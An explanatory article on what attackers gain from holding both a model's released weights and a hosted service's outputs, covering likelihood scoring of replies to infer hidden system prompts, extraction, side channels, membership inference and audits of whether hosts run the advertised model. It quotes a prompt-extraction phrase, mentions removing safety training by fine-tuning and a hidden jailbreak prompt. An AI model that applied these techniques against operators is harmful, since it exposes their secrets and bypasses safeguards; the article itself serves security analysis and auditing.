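# Releasing model weights while running a public service: what attackers gain by combining the two

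## Released weights, hosted services and what each one keeps secret

A large language model is a program that continues text. Nearly everything it has learned is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and fixed afterwards. A company can publish the weights, so that anyone with powerful enough machines can run, inspect and alter the model. It can also keep the weights private, run the model on its own machines, and let the public send text and get text back through a website or an API (an interface for other people's programs). Several companies do both. DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France run public services for models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI keeps the weights of its main models private but has published those of two related models.

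Releasing a model's weights while running a public service raises a security question that neither raises alone. An attacker can collect text from the service and examine it with a complete copy of the model that produced it, or may have produced it. "Paired access" means having both the weights of a released model and outputs from a hosted service that runs that model or a related one. How much an attacker can do with paired access depends on what the vendor still keeps secret and on whether the released and hosted models are the same.

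### How a model writes

Models work in tokens: fragments of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one, from a fixed vocabulary. For gpt-oss, the pair of models that OpenAI released in August 2025, the vocabulary has 201,088 entries, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). At each step the model takes all the tokens so far and computes a score *z* for every entry in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

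*p*(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that after "The cat sat on the" the model at temperature 1 gives "mat" a probability of 0.5, "sofa" 0.3, "floor" 0.15 and "roof" 0.05. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them so they sum to 1, so "mat" rises to about 0.68 and "roof" falls below 0.01. Higher temperatures flatten the distribution. A temperature of 0 means greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most likely token, according to documentation from the hosting company Parasail (*Parameters*).

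Two further settings cut off the unlikely end. Top-k keeps only the *k* most likely tokens and so removes the "long tail" of improbable ones, in the words of a reseller's guide, AI/ML API's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, which advises most users to adjust only the temperature. With *k* = 2, only "mat" and "sofa" survive, at 0.625 and 0.375 after rescaling. Top-p keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With *p* = 0.9 the group is "mat", "sofa" and "floor", and "roof" becomes impossible, not merely rare. (So a single "roof" in the output would rule out that setting, if everything else about the input were known.)

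The software then picks the next token using a pseudo-random generator, which is deterministic arithmetic that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long series of numbers that look random. Each of the four untrimmed tokens takes a stretch of the line from 0 to 1, with "mat" running up to 0.5, "sofa" from 0.5 to 0.8, and so on. If the generator produces 0.62, the next token is "sofa". The software appends it to the text and repeats the whole procedure. The same weights, input, settings and seed therefore give the same text, at least on the same hardware and software, since small rounding differences can change the result of a close draw.

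Some services let the caller set these controls. NVIDIA hosts a DeepSeek model on its own machines, and the sample request in NVIDIA's *deepseek-v4-pro-0813* sets temperature to 1, top-p to 0.95 and the seed to 42. Others offer less control. According to OpenAI's API reference, *Create chat completion*, the available parameters differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models.

Logprobs are the logarithms of these probabilities, about −0.69 for "mat" and −3.00 for "roof". The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which becomes inconveniently small after a few hundred tokens, so it is easier to add the logarithms. A reply's probability under an assumed prompt and settings is its likelihood. Much of what an outsider can do with a private copy of the model consists of computing the likelihood of the same reply under different guesses about the prompt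 and settings and seeing which guess fits best.

An API may also return some logprobs. In a copy from June 2024, DeepSeek's *Create chat completion* offered them for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, which is useful but covers only a small fraction of the vocabulary. Someone with the weights can compute the logprob of every token after any input, with no vendor counting the queries.

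An operator who builds a chatbot usually puts a system prompt before the user's message, with rules, a persona, or a description of the tools the model may call. In gpt-oss's published chat format, system messages outrank developer messages, which outrank the user's, and the model is trained to settle conflicts in that order. The system prompt can also include settings, such as the line "Reasoning: low", which instructs gpt-oss to think briefly. But the model receives all of this text as one sequence of tokens, so the system prompt can shift the probability of every token that comes after it, and the reply carries some trace of text that the user cannot see.

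### White-box and black-box access

The usual terms for the two kinds of access, white-box and black-box, are older than chatbots. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) compared five machine learning providers whose customers uploaded data, trained a small prediction model and then queried it. They called a model white-box if users could download it for local use and black-box if users could only query it. BigML and PredictionIO allowed downloads, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google did not. The researchers studied how to copy a black-box model by querying it. On Amazon's service, they trained a model on images of digits in their own account, then reproduced it exactly with 650 queries in 70 seconds.

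The distinction between white-box and black-box access still applies to language models. White-box access means having the weights, and therefore every internal value, probability and gradient (the rate at which an output would change if an input or weight changed slightly). Black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs. Where the vendor has published the weights, the 2016 attack is pointless because the attacker already has the model it would copy, and the interesting secrets are in what surrounds the weights.

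"Open weights" is a narrower term than "open source". Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, separate three things a developer can publish: the weights, the training data, and the pipeline (the code and documentation for building the model). They list Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Mistral Large 3 among the models with open weights only. OLMo and Pythia, from two research organisations, are released with all three, while OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Google's Gemini 3 are released with none. So people who download a model typically get its weights without the training data or the pipeline used to build it.

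Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are public. A vendor that regrets releasing weights while running a public service can therefore change only the service.

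### What stays secret after a release

Publishing the weights reveals how the model turns inputs into probabilities. Some inputs remain secret because the operator's system prompt and other users' messages stay on the operator's machines.

The service may add a good deal of text besides the system prompt. In a 13 November 2026 entry in its *Change Log* (2026), DeepSeek described how its app combines the model with web search, file reading and link fetching, and offered developers the same features with "context assembly handled by the service". A reply that follows a web search depends on the pages the search returned, so someone who wants to recompute the reply's probabilities exactly would need those pages in the form and order in which the model received them.

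A service can also hide part of the model's output. The gpt-oss chat format puts the model's reasoning and its answer to the user in separate channels. A service that shows only the answer hides the tokens that came just before it and shaped it. This seems at least as difficult for an attacker as a hidden system prompt, because the reasoning is different every time, while a system prompt stays the same over many conversations.

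A caller who sets the seed knows it, but a stranger who finds the resulting text on a web page doesn't. If the service picks the seed and doesn't report it, the caller doesn't know it either.

Filters run outside the model. DeepSeek's November update includes an optional safety check that reviews the model's inputs and outputs and returns a refusal marker if it finds a risk. OpenAI tells developers that its API and products have system-level protections, and that they may have to build their own to get the same for gpt-oss. A downloaded copy comes without these protections, and Zingg and colleagues observe that nobody can enforce an output filter on a copy running on someone else's machine. The private copy therefore shows what the model would write, including text that the service might block.

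A company that runs an API can monitor and record how customers use it. Tse and colleagues stress that developers lose this visibility once a model's weights are released. The vendor's records of who asked what remain private, but they don't include an attacker's experiments on a downloaded copy.

Finally, the vendor may keep training the model and deploy the new version without publishing its weights. The released weights then differ from those of the model the public service runs.

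When a model is available only through an API, all of this is secret, and so are the weights. An outsider gets replies and perhaps a few logprobs per position, but no gradients. Some information about a closed model can still be public. OpenAI has published the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) for gpt-oss in an open-source library, and that tokenizer extends the one used by GPT-4o, a closed model.

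### Three arrangements

#### The service runs the released model

DeepSeek, by its own account, now releases model weights while running a public service. It says its website, app and API moved to a model named DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 on 17 October 2026. It also offers weights under exactly that name, with the permissive MIT licence, on Hugging Face, a public site where developers post models. It launched its V4 generation the same way on 24 April, when DeepSeek (2026) announced a preview as "officially live & open-sourced".

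This case favours an attacker most, because with the right input and settings, the probabilities they compute on their own hardware should match those the service used to generate its output. A matching model name is only the vendor's claim that the two models are the same. The service might run a compressed version, for example, though outsiders have statistical tests for such differences.

#### The service runs a modified or newer version

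DeepSeek's own year shows how easily the match slips. A program that asked its API for "deepseek-v4-flash" reached the April preview until 31 July. From that day it reached a version with the same architecture and size that DeepSeek had "only re-post-trained", meaning that the company had redone the late stage of training, which shapes behaviour, and left the rest alone. From 10 September the same name led to V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture. That makes three models behind one name in under five months. The July change applied to the API only, and the website and app stayed on what they had been running. An attacker with a pile of saved replies needs to know when each one was produced, and through which door. (NVIDIA's sample request, by contrast, names the dated version 0813.)

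Sometimes the service runs ahead of the download. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, reported on 12 August that the newest Pro model was available through an API only, and that he couldn't confirm whether the weights would follow. They did, as he added in an update: 893 gigabytes of them. In the meantime the nearest thing anyone could download was the Pro model from April. (The size is a reminder of what "anyone can run it" means for the biggest models. Tse and colleagues expect serious misuse of them to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning such models takes substantial computing power and expertise.)

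By contrast, the released weights of Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, were newer than the hosted preview. *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead in open AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral opened the preview through its API on 6 October 2026 and promised the weights for 27 October. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the release two days after that date. Mistral had trained the released version for three more weeks with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers.

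The changes raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding work at a command line, from 28% (Mistral's own figure for the preview) to 41%, while the model produced 30% fewer tokens. Anyone who saved replies from the preview therefore has text from a model whose weights Mistral has not released, although the published model is a close descendant. It is hard to guess from a coding score how far the two models' probabilities differ on ordinary prose, but on coding tasks an exact reconstruction looks unpromising. The API presumably moved to the improved version when the weights came out, in which case Mistral's service and release would match again, as DeepSeek's do.

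Both vendors' mismatches lasted for weeks at most. Judging by these cases, the arrangement is more often a temporary phase between two releases than a settled policy, though vendors have no obligation to publish the next version.

#### The service runs a closed sibling

OpenAI has never published the weights of GPT-4o or o4-mini, which it was serving when it released gpt-oss. The gpt-oss models are separate, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, but OpenAI lists several things they share with its closed models. They use the tokenizer of GPT-4o and o4-mini plus some extra tokens for marking up a conversation, so ordinary text should break into the same pieces in all of them. OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters to remove material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the gpt-oss training data. It used techniques similar to those for o3, another closed model,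 in later training, and says this gave the gpt-oss models a "personality" close to that of the models in ChatGPT.

None of that makes the probabilities the same. Anyone with the gpt-oss weights can compute exact probabilities for gpt-oss, but can at best make an informed guess about those of any model in ChatGPT. The model card dates from August 2025, so it can't show how much OpenAI's later closed models still have in common with the released pair. The weights may offer indirect evidence, and researchers have searched them for traces of training data that the closed models might share.

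## What an attacker gains by holding both the weights and the outputs

In paired access, the attacker has a released model's full weights and outputs that a hosted service produced with that model or a relative of it. The outputs may come from the attacker's own conversations with the service or from those that other people posted online. The attacker uses the private copy of the model to learn something the vendor or operator withheld, such as a system prompt, or to work out how to make the service misbehave.

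Many attacks on these vendors need only the weights or only the API. A claimed attack therefore counts as a gain from combining the two only if the attacker could not get the same result with either one alone. Otherwise, the risk comes from releasing the weights or from running the service, and doing both does not add to it.

### Applying the test

An attacker needs only the weights to remove a model's safety training, so closing the vendor's website would not hinder them. Zingg and colleagues cite several demonstrations that people can remove this training cheaply by fine-tuning, which means training the downloaded model a little further.

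An attacker can try to get a chatbot's instructions using only the API, by typing something like "repeat everything above this line". This can work even if nobody outside the company has the model's weights.

*Don't Change My View* (2025) describes Prompt Detective, a method for checking whether a service uses a system prompt that the investigator already has. The investigator asks the model the same questions many times under the service's own prompt and under the candidate prompt. A second program turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the investigator compares the two groups' averages. Repeatedly shuffling the replies between the groups and recomputing the comparison shows how large a difference chance alone would produce. A private copy of the model would be convenient for generating the candidate's replies, but a developer API that accepts a customer's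 own system prompt would also work, so Prompt Detective fails the test for paired access.

In principle, anyone who can sample from a service often enough can estimate its probabilities by counting. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) does roughly this, and gives the repeated queries as its main limitation, since an attacker who can see probabilities gets the same information from a single pass of the model over the text. Estimating a probability of 5% with a typical error of a tenth of its value takes about 1,900 samples, and that covers only one token position under one guess about the prompt. A 200-token reply would take hundreds of thousands of queries, all of which the vendor can log and bill. So it seems fair for the test to ask whether the API alone would give the same result *at a comparable cost*, and here it would not.

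How much an attacker gains from having the weights also depends on what the API returns. If a service accepted any text under any system prompt and returned the logprob of every token in that text, its customers could do most of the scoring described below without the weights.

### The argument that attackers have both

Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, argue that paired access is realistic. The argument is part of their threat model (their assumptions about what an attacker can do) for a method of recovering hidden prompts. They name Qwen, which is Alibaba's model family, and DeepSeek as leading vendors that publish weights while offering a public web service, and conclude that an attacker can collect the service's outputs and have white-box access too. Spelled out, the argument is:

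1. The vendor releases a model's weights.
2. The vendor runs a public service.
3. The service runs those weights.
4. Therefore an attacker can have a model's outputs and white-box access to the same model.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first two premises are easy to check. Ye and colleagues' appendix adds Mistral, Falcon and DBRX to the list, and Zingg and colleagues' examples of open-weight models, current to October 2026, include all five families except DBRX. Anyone can see whether a company has a public website.

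The argument depends on the service running the released weights, a premise that Ye and colleagues leave implicit in the phrase "the underlying LLM". But the name a vendor uses doesn't identify a specific model. One name in DeepSeek's API referred to three different models in under five months, so the premise can be true for a given download in July and false in August.

The premise that the attacker knows which model produced the output is much more likely to hold in the same paper's second scenario, distributed inference. In this setup, which PETALS (built by Hugging Face and Yandex Research) uses, several people's computers each run a few consecutive layers of a model and pass the intermediate values along. The last participant sees the output but not the prompt, and knows which model produced it because their own machine ran part of it, whereas a website visitor has to rely on the vendor's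 claim or a statistical test.

The effect of a mismatch between the released weights and the served model depends on the attack. Ye and colleagues ran their main experiments on a copy of Meta's LLaMA2-7B-Chat, not on a live service, so their results don't bear directly on the premise. Their method lost only a little accuracy when they used an unrelated model in the decoding step instead of the exact one. This helps an attacker who is unsure what a service runs, but it weakens the case that paired access is the problem, because the vendor's own release adds little if someone else's open model works nearly as well. The release matters most for attacks that need the service's exact probabilities.

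### Scoring a reply under rival hypotheses

Suppose the attacker has a reply from the service and two guesses about the system prompt that preceded it. On their private copy of the model, they put the first guess before the user's message, append the reply, and run the model over the whole text without generating anything new. At each position, the model gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the attacker records the probability of the token that came next. They then do the same with the second guess.

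For a hypothesis *h* about the prompt and settings, and a reply with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the score is

log *L*(*h*) = Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *h*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Dividing by *n* gives the mean log-likelihood per token. When computed without the guessed prompt, this is a standard score for detecting machine-written text. *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2024) uses it this way and distinguishes the "source model" that wrote a text from the "scoring model" that evaluates it. Detectors often have to score a text with a different model from the one that wrote it. With paired access, an attacker can use the same model, provided the service runs the released weights.

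The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule turns it into odds:

odds after seeing the reply = odds before × exp(log *L*(*A*) − log *L*(*B*))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the token "sofa" has probability 0.30 under prompt A and 0.20 under prompt B, and that the next token, "and", has probability 0.40 under A and 0.42 under B. The first token is 1.5 times as likely under A, and the second is slightly more likely under B. Together they are about 1.43 times as likely under A, which is very weak evidence for A, but a reply has hundreds of tokens, and the evidence from them can add up.

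There is a theoretical reason to use this ratio. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) notes that once we fix what an attacker knows, the best possible test is a likelihood ratio test. The paper is discussing attacks on training data, but the principle applies generally in statistics. Defenders can use it too. In *PromptKeeper* (2024), the operator scores each of its own replies given the real system prompt, then checks whether the score is more typical of replies that carry no information about the prompt or of replies that leak some. Generating the reply already produces the score, so the operator doesn't have to compute it separately.

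The hypothesis can include anything that affects the reply, such as the temperature, a top-p cutoff, the seed, or a document the user may have pasted in.

#### A worked example

Suppose the true prompt scores 0.05 nats (units of natural logarithm) per token better than a rival, making the observed tokens about 5% more probable on average. Nobody would notice this difference by reading the reply, but over 200 tokens the advantage adds up to 10 nats, and exp(10) is about 22,000. If the two prompts were equally plausible beforehand, the odds are now about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the true one.

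An attacker will usually have more than two candidates. Suppose there are a million rivals, each as plausible beforehand as the true prompt and each 0.05 nats per token behind it. The initial odds against the true prompt are then a million to one. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, and 13.8 / 0.05 is about 276, so after roughly 276 tokens the true prompt is as probable as all its rivals combined. At 200 tokens its probability is still only about 2%, even though it is far more probable than any single rival. By about 370 tokens it reaches 99%.

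Doubling the number of rival candidates adds only 14 tokens to the text an attacker needs, because the amount needed grows with the logarithm of that number. The computing time for a simple search grows in proportion to the number of candidates, because the search has to score each one.

#### Why real tokens are less tidy

The example assumes that every token contributes the same 0.05 nats. In a real reply, most tokens contribute almost nothing (after "New York" in an address, "City" is likely under any prompt), a few contribute a lot, and some are evidence for the wrong hypothesis. Suppose the contributions still average 0.05 nats but have a standard deviation of 0.3. If they were independent, about 95% of 200-token replies would give a total between 1.5 and 18.5 nats. At the low end the odds are below 5 to 1, and at the high end they are around 100 million to 1.

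The token scores within a reply aren't independent. Each token is scored given the earlier part of the reply, which may already reveal the information in the system prompt. If the prompt includes an instruction to use pirate slang, the first "Arr" is strong evidence of it. By the third sentence, the model would probably continue in pirate slang under any system prompt, so later tokens add little. Scores from separate conversations under the same prompt can be added together, which suggests that an attacker would learn more from many short replies in separate conversations than from one long reply.

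Some rival prompts are harder to rule out than others. "Answer briefly" and "Keep your answers short" might produce nearly identical probabilities. With an advantage of only 0.001 nats per token, the true prompt would need almost 14,000 tokens, instead of 276, to draw level with a million rivals. Scoring can therefore reveal what a prompt means well before it reveals the exact wording, and the meaning may be enough for someone who wants to copy a product.

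Scoring ranks candidate prompts but doesn't generate them, so an attacker also needs a method for generating plausible candidates that include the true prompt. Trying every sequence is infeasible, because the gpt-oss vocabulary allows about 10¹⁰⁶ sequences of just 20 tokens. The quality of the generation method may matter more than the precision of the scoring.

Errors in the attacker's other assumptions can outweigh a difference of 0.05 nats. If the service put a hidden chain of reasoning or a page of search results before the reply, and the attacker leaves it out, every hypothesis gets the wrong score. This does no harm if it lowers all the scores equally, but it may not. Cutoffs such as top-p make small errors especially damaging. If the attacker's copy differs slightly from the service's model, a token that just made the cutoff on the service may miss it on the copy, giving the true hypothesis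 a probability of zero. A cautious attacker would score without the cutoff and lose some precision.

### Old replies and new weights

This procedure doesn't require the attacker to have the weights when the service writes the reply. An attacker can save a reply today and score it next year if the vendor publishes that model's weights in the meantime. This is an inference from how the scoring works, not a reported attack.

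Brännvall and colleagues make a related point about the risk that outsiders could identify people in a model's training data. They observe that anyone who collected a service's answers still has them after the service is changed or shut down, and can attack them again when better methods or extra data become available. A model's weights would be unusually useful extra data.

An operator who built a chatbot on an API-only model may have judged, correctly at the time, that outsiders could do little with its replies except read them. If the vendor then publishes the weights, a decision the operator may have had no say in, anyone who saved those replies can score them. Changing the system prompt on release day protects only later conversations.

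The August release of DeepSeek's newest V4 Pro model is a small example. Once the weights were available to download, anyone with replies saved earlier from the API could score them exactly, assuming the service had been running the same weights. Saved replies from the Mistral Large 4 preview are less exposed, because Mistral trained the model further before releasing it.

The damage depends on how long the secret stays valuable and who can get the replies. A system prompt replaced a year ago may interest nobody. A contract pasted into a chat could stay sensitive for much longer, but an attacker would need the replies from that chat, which usually only the user and the service have. The most exposed material is probably the replies that users posted publicly and whatever the attacker collected directly from the service.

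Nobody can recall published weights, so Brännvall and colleagues argue that every protective measure has to come before release. One option is to test against an attacker who knows more than the expected attacker would. They point out that this leaves a margin for better-informed attackers but may not cover someone who later invents a better method.

### Model extraction and distillation

Model extraction also starts with outputs from a service, but the attacker wants the model itself. *VertMark* (2026) describes one version, in which the attacker queries a model as a black box and trains a substitute on the answers. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and developers also do it legitimately with their own models. Brännvall and colleagues cite one provider's account of extraction campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges.

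An extraction attack tries to copy a model using only its API. An attacker who holds both the weights and the outputs already has what a perfect extraction would produce, and wants to know what the service fed into the model.

### Timing, power and radio measurements

Some attackers take measurements from the hardware running a model instead of reading its output. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, placed a small magnetic probe against the underside of a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, while it ran a small Llama model. They used the electromagnetic signal to identify which of 50 medical and privacy-related keywords the model had just generated, with 97.2% accuracy. They also mention attacks based on monitoring a processor's memory cache, and one that infers the topic of a conversation from the size and timing of encrypted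 network packets.

These attacks make sense when the attacker can't see the text. An attacker with paired access already has the text and doesn't need to get near the machine or the network.

The published weights do help with the probe, though. To go beyond the 50 keywords, Alhalawani and colleagues estimated the 2,048 internal numbers that the model computes just before choosing a token, then multiplied them by a table from the public weights to rank all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary. For words missing from their training measurements, the correct token had a median rank of 54. So white-box access can strengthen an attack that also relies on a physical measurement. The attack involves no hosted service, so it isn't paired access as defined here.

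### Membership inference

Membership inference is the attempt to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Zingg and colleagues' review finds that these attacks are only marginally stronger against open-weight models than against closed ones. Both kinds of attack are generally weak against large general-purpose models and do better against fine-tuned ones. Researchers have compared white-box and black-box membership inference for years, so if white-box access gave a large advantage in general, one would expect it to show in this work.

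*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) calls black-box attacks nearly as effective as white-box ones, citing research from 2019 to 2023. Its reasoning follows a theoretical result in one of the cited papers, *White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019). That paper showed that, under a few assumptions about how trained parameters are distributed, the best possible membership inference attack depends only on the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the record being tested. For text, the loss is the negative mean log-likelihood. But the black-box attacker in the 2019 result can see the loss, which an ordinary chatbot doesn't show.

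Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, dispute the theory that the best membership inference attack needs only a model's loss. They show that the theory fails for models trained by stochastic gradient descent, the usual family of training methods, where the best attack also needs the parameters, and they built an attack that uses them. However, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) reports an attack on language models that uses only generated text, comes close to white-box methods on most datasets, and beats them on one. Having the weights may therefore help in theory, but the practical advantage looks small so far.

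By the test, membership inference against a released model isn't a paired-access attack, because the weights are enough and the service's replies add nothing. The finding is still useful for judging attacks that need both the weights and the replies. Likelihood scoring doesn't use gradients or internal values, so its advantage over the API comes from unlimited access to the output probabilities. Other attacks may gain more from the weights themselves. Brännvall and colleagues mention work in which researchers reconstructed a significant part of the training data from a trained classifier's parameters, which also needs no hosted service.

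## Checking whether the service runs the released model

Scoring a reply on a private copy of a model only works if the copy and the service's model are nearly the same. Customers also want to know whether the two match, because many companies sell access to popular open models by the token and could save money by secretly running something cheaper. Anyone with the released weights can check, because the weights determine what the output should look like.

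### Degrees of sameness

A service runs a released model exactly if it uses the published weights at their published precision, applies the caller's settings and adds no text of its own. Many services depart from this a little. A host may quantize the weights, storing each number in 8 or 4 bits instead of the usual 16 to save memory. It may impose its own temperature or cutoffs, or insert a system prompt. The vendor may have trained the model further since releasing it. A dishonest host may send some or all requests to a cheaper model while billing for the advertised one.

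Even a developer's own service can behave differently from the released weights. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, reports that the developer of Qwen applies a presence penalty of about 1.5 on its own endpoint (the address to which programs send requests). A presence penalty lowers the score of every token that has already appeared. At temperature 1, this penalty cuts the odds of a repeated token relative to a token that hasn't appeared to about 22% of what they would be without it. The penalty isn't deceptive, but someone who assumes default settings will compute the wrong probabilities.

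### Why identical weights can give different text

Sending the same prompt to the service and to a local copy and comparing the texts is not a reliable check, because the texts can differ even when the two models are identical. This happens at ordinary temperatures because each run makes its own random choices, but it also happens at temperature 0.

Rounding can make the same model compute slightly different results from the same input. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model performs an enormous number of additions per token. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), their order depends on the type of graphics processor, the software version,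 and the number of other requests the server is handling in the same batch. Mixture-of-experts models pass each token through only a few of many sub-networks. These sub-networks have limited capacity, so other customers' text can also affect which of them process yours.

Once a rounding difference changes a close choice between tokens, the model continues from different text and the two replies diverge. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by He and Thinking Machines Lab, who ran one input 1,000 times through a large Qwen model at temperature 0 and got 80 different outputs. The same researchers showed that special routines can remove much of this variation on fixed hardware, but an outside checker rarely has the same hardware and software as the host.

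Sampling also adds a mismatch. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, uses a method called Gumbel-Max instead of dividing the line from 0 to 1 among the candidate tokens. A token's probability is the same under both methods, but the same seed will generally produce different text.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) summarises earlier work by Cai and colleagues, who found that simple output comparisons fail under this kind of harmless variation. The tests that work are statistical, and they differ mainly in how much they need from the service.

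### Comparing two piles of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a two-sample test to check whether two samples of text come from the same distribution. One sample comes from the service, which only has to return text. The other normally comes from a local copy of the weights, but it could come from the same service a month earlier, so customers of a closed model can use the test to detect a change. Checking a service against a released model, however, requires both the weights and the service's outputs.

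In their main experiments the procedure goes like this:

1. Take 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles, each 100 characters long, and ask for a continuation of up to 50 tokens.
2. Collect an average of 10 continuations per fragment from the service and as many from the reference.
3. For each pair of continuations of the same fragment, count the positions at which both have the same token. This count is a simple string kernel, a measure of similarity between two strings.
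4. Compare the agreement within each pile with the agreement between the piles.
5. Draw both piles from the reference, over and over, to see how large a gap chance alone produces. Flag the service if its gap is larger than 95% of these.

The quantity in step 4 is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2 E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

Here *x* and *x*′ are two texts from the reference, *y* and *y*′ are two texts from the service, and *k* is the number of positions where two texts match. Suppose the texts are one token long, the reference outputs "mat" and "sofa" equally often, and the service outputs "mat" 90% of the time and "sofa" 10%. Two reference texts match with probability 0.5, two service texts with probability 0.82, and a reference text and a service text with probability 0.5. The discrepancy is 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. If the service also output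 each word half the time, the discrepancy would be zero.

The test's power is the probability that it catches a real difference. Gao and colleagues found a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five Llama and Mistral models. A watermark is a slight statistical bias that makes a host's text recognisable later. The test did much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights, a difference few customers would mind. It detected a swap to another model almost every time, except between closely related Llama models, where power fell to about 75%.

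The test also detected further training more than half the time after only 42 small steps on programming examples, even though it used only continuations of Wikipedia text. A vendor that trains its hosted model after a release can therefore expect outsiders to notice the change from unrelated prompts, but working out what the vendor trained it on is much harder.

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints that nine companies ran for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. An endpoint passed if its output was consistent with Meta's weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision. Eleven failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed. Its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo was, which seems a lot for a service selling it as Llama. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that would change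 the output. (Liang co-founded one of the nine, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says the company saw no results before publication.)

The audit covers third-party hosts, so it doesn't measure how often vendors' own services match their releases. But it shows that an open model's name on a price list is weak evidence of what is running.

Because the string kernel counts matches position by position, it compares only how often each token appears at each position and can miss differences in how tokens are combined. A service that writes "red car" and "blue bus" equally often would look identical to one that writes "red bus" and "blue car". Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a discrepancy of zero doesn't prove equality, although a quantized model is unlikely to differ only in this way by accident. The kernel is also sensitive to trivial differences. In a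 later audit, one host's API left out the space at the start of each reply, and the test flagged it every time. The rejection rate fell to about 21% once the researchers put the space back.

### Ranking one reply among a hundred

That later audit, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), guards against a host that notices repeated prompts and answers them with the genuine model. It sends each prompt only once, and the prompts can be ordinary user questions. The test again needs only text from the service, but the auditor must have the weights.

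For each prompt, the auditor generates 100 replies on the local copy and computes a log-rank score for each of them and for the service's reply. At each position in a reply, the local model ranks its vocabulary from most to least likely, and the auditor takes the natural log of the rank of the token that appears there. A first-ranked token contributes 0, a second-ranked token 0.69 and a fiftieth-ranked token 3.9. The reply's score is the average of these values, so replies full of unexpected tokens score high.

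The auditor then finds where the service's reply falls among the 100 local ones. If the service runs the same model with the same settings, its reply is equally likely to fall at any position. Over 100 prompts, these positions, scaled from 0 to 1, should spread evenly. A standard test (Cramér–von Mises) measures how far they depart from an even spread. If they cluster near 1, the service is writing text that is unlikely under the released model.

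Zhu and colleagues also wanted to detect hosts that divert only part of their traffic, so they averaged the rank test's power over every possible share of diverted requests. Out of a perfect 1, the rank test scored 0.39 to 0.64 against 4-bit versions of three models, higher than the string-kernel test each time. Both tests mostly missed 8-bit versions, scoring 0.16 or less. But the rank test was good at detecting a host that adds a hidden jailbreaking prompt (text meant to switch off a model's safety training), scoring 0.86 to 0.90.

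The test assumes that an honest service uses the same settings as the auditor, and *API-TAIL* challenges this assumption. Mei and colleagues required every test to accept 16 to 19 legitimate ways of serving a model, with different temperatures, cutoffs, penalties, precisions and default prompts. With 200 requests, their adapted versions of the string-kernel and rank tests never caught a host that diverted 10% of requests to another model. It seems fair to discount this result a little, because Mei and colleagues invented a rival method. Still, any test that has to accept more kinds of honest service will let more dishonesty through.

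Their remedy rests on a difference in pattern. Changing the temperature makes all the replies slightly more or less surprising, while diverting a tenth of the requests makes a few replies very surprising. They score each reply as

*z* = Σₜ (*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

where *s*ₜ is the surprisal of the token at position *t* (minus the logarithm of its probability), *H*ₜ is the surprisal the model expects there on average, and σₜ² is its variance. They choose the single temperature at which the scores of the whole batch balance around zero. Then they count the replies still above 3, which should be rare if the service is honest.

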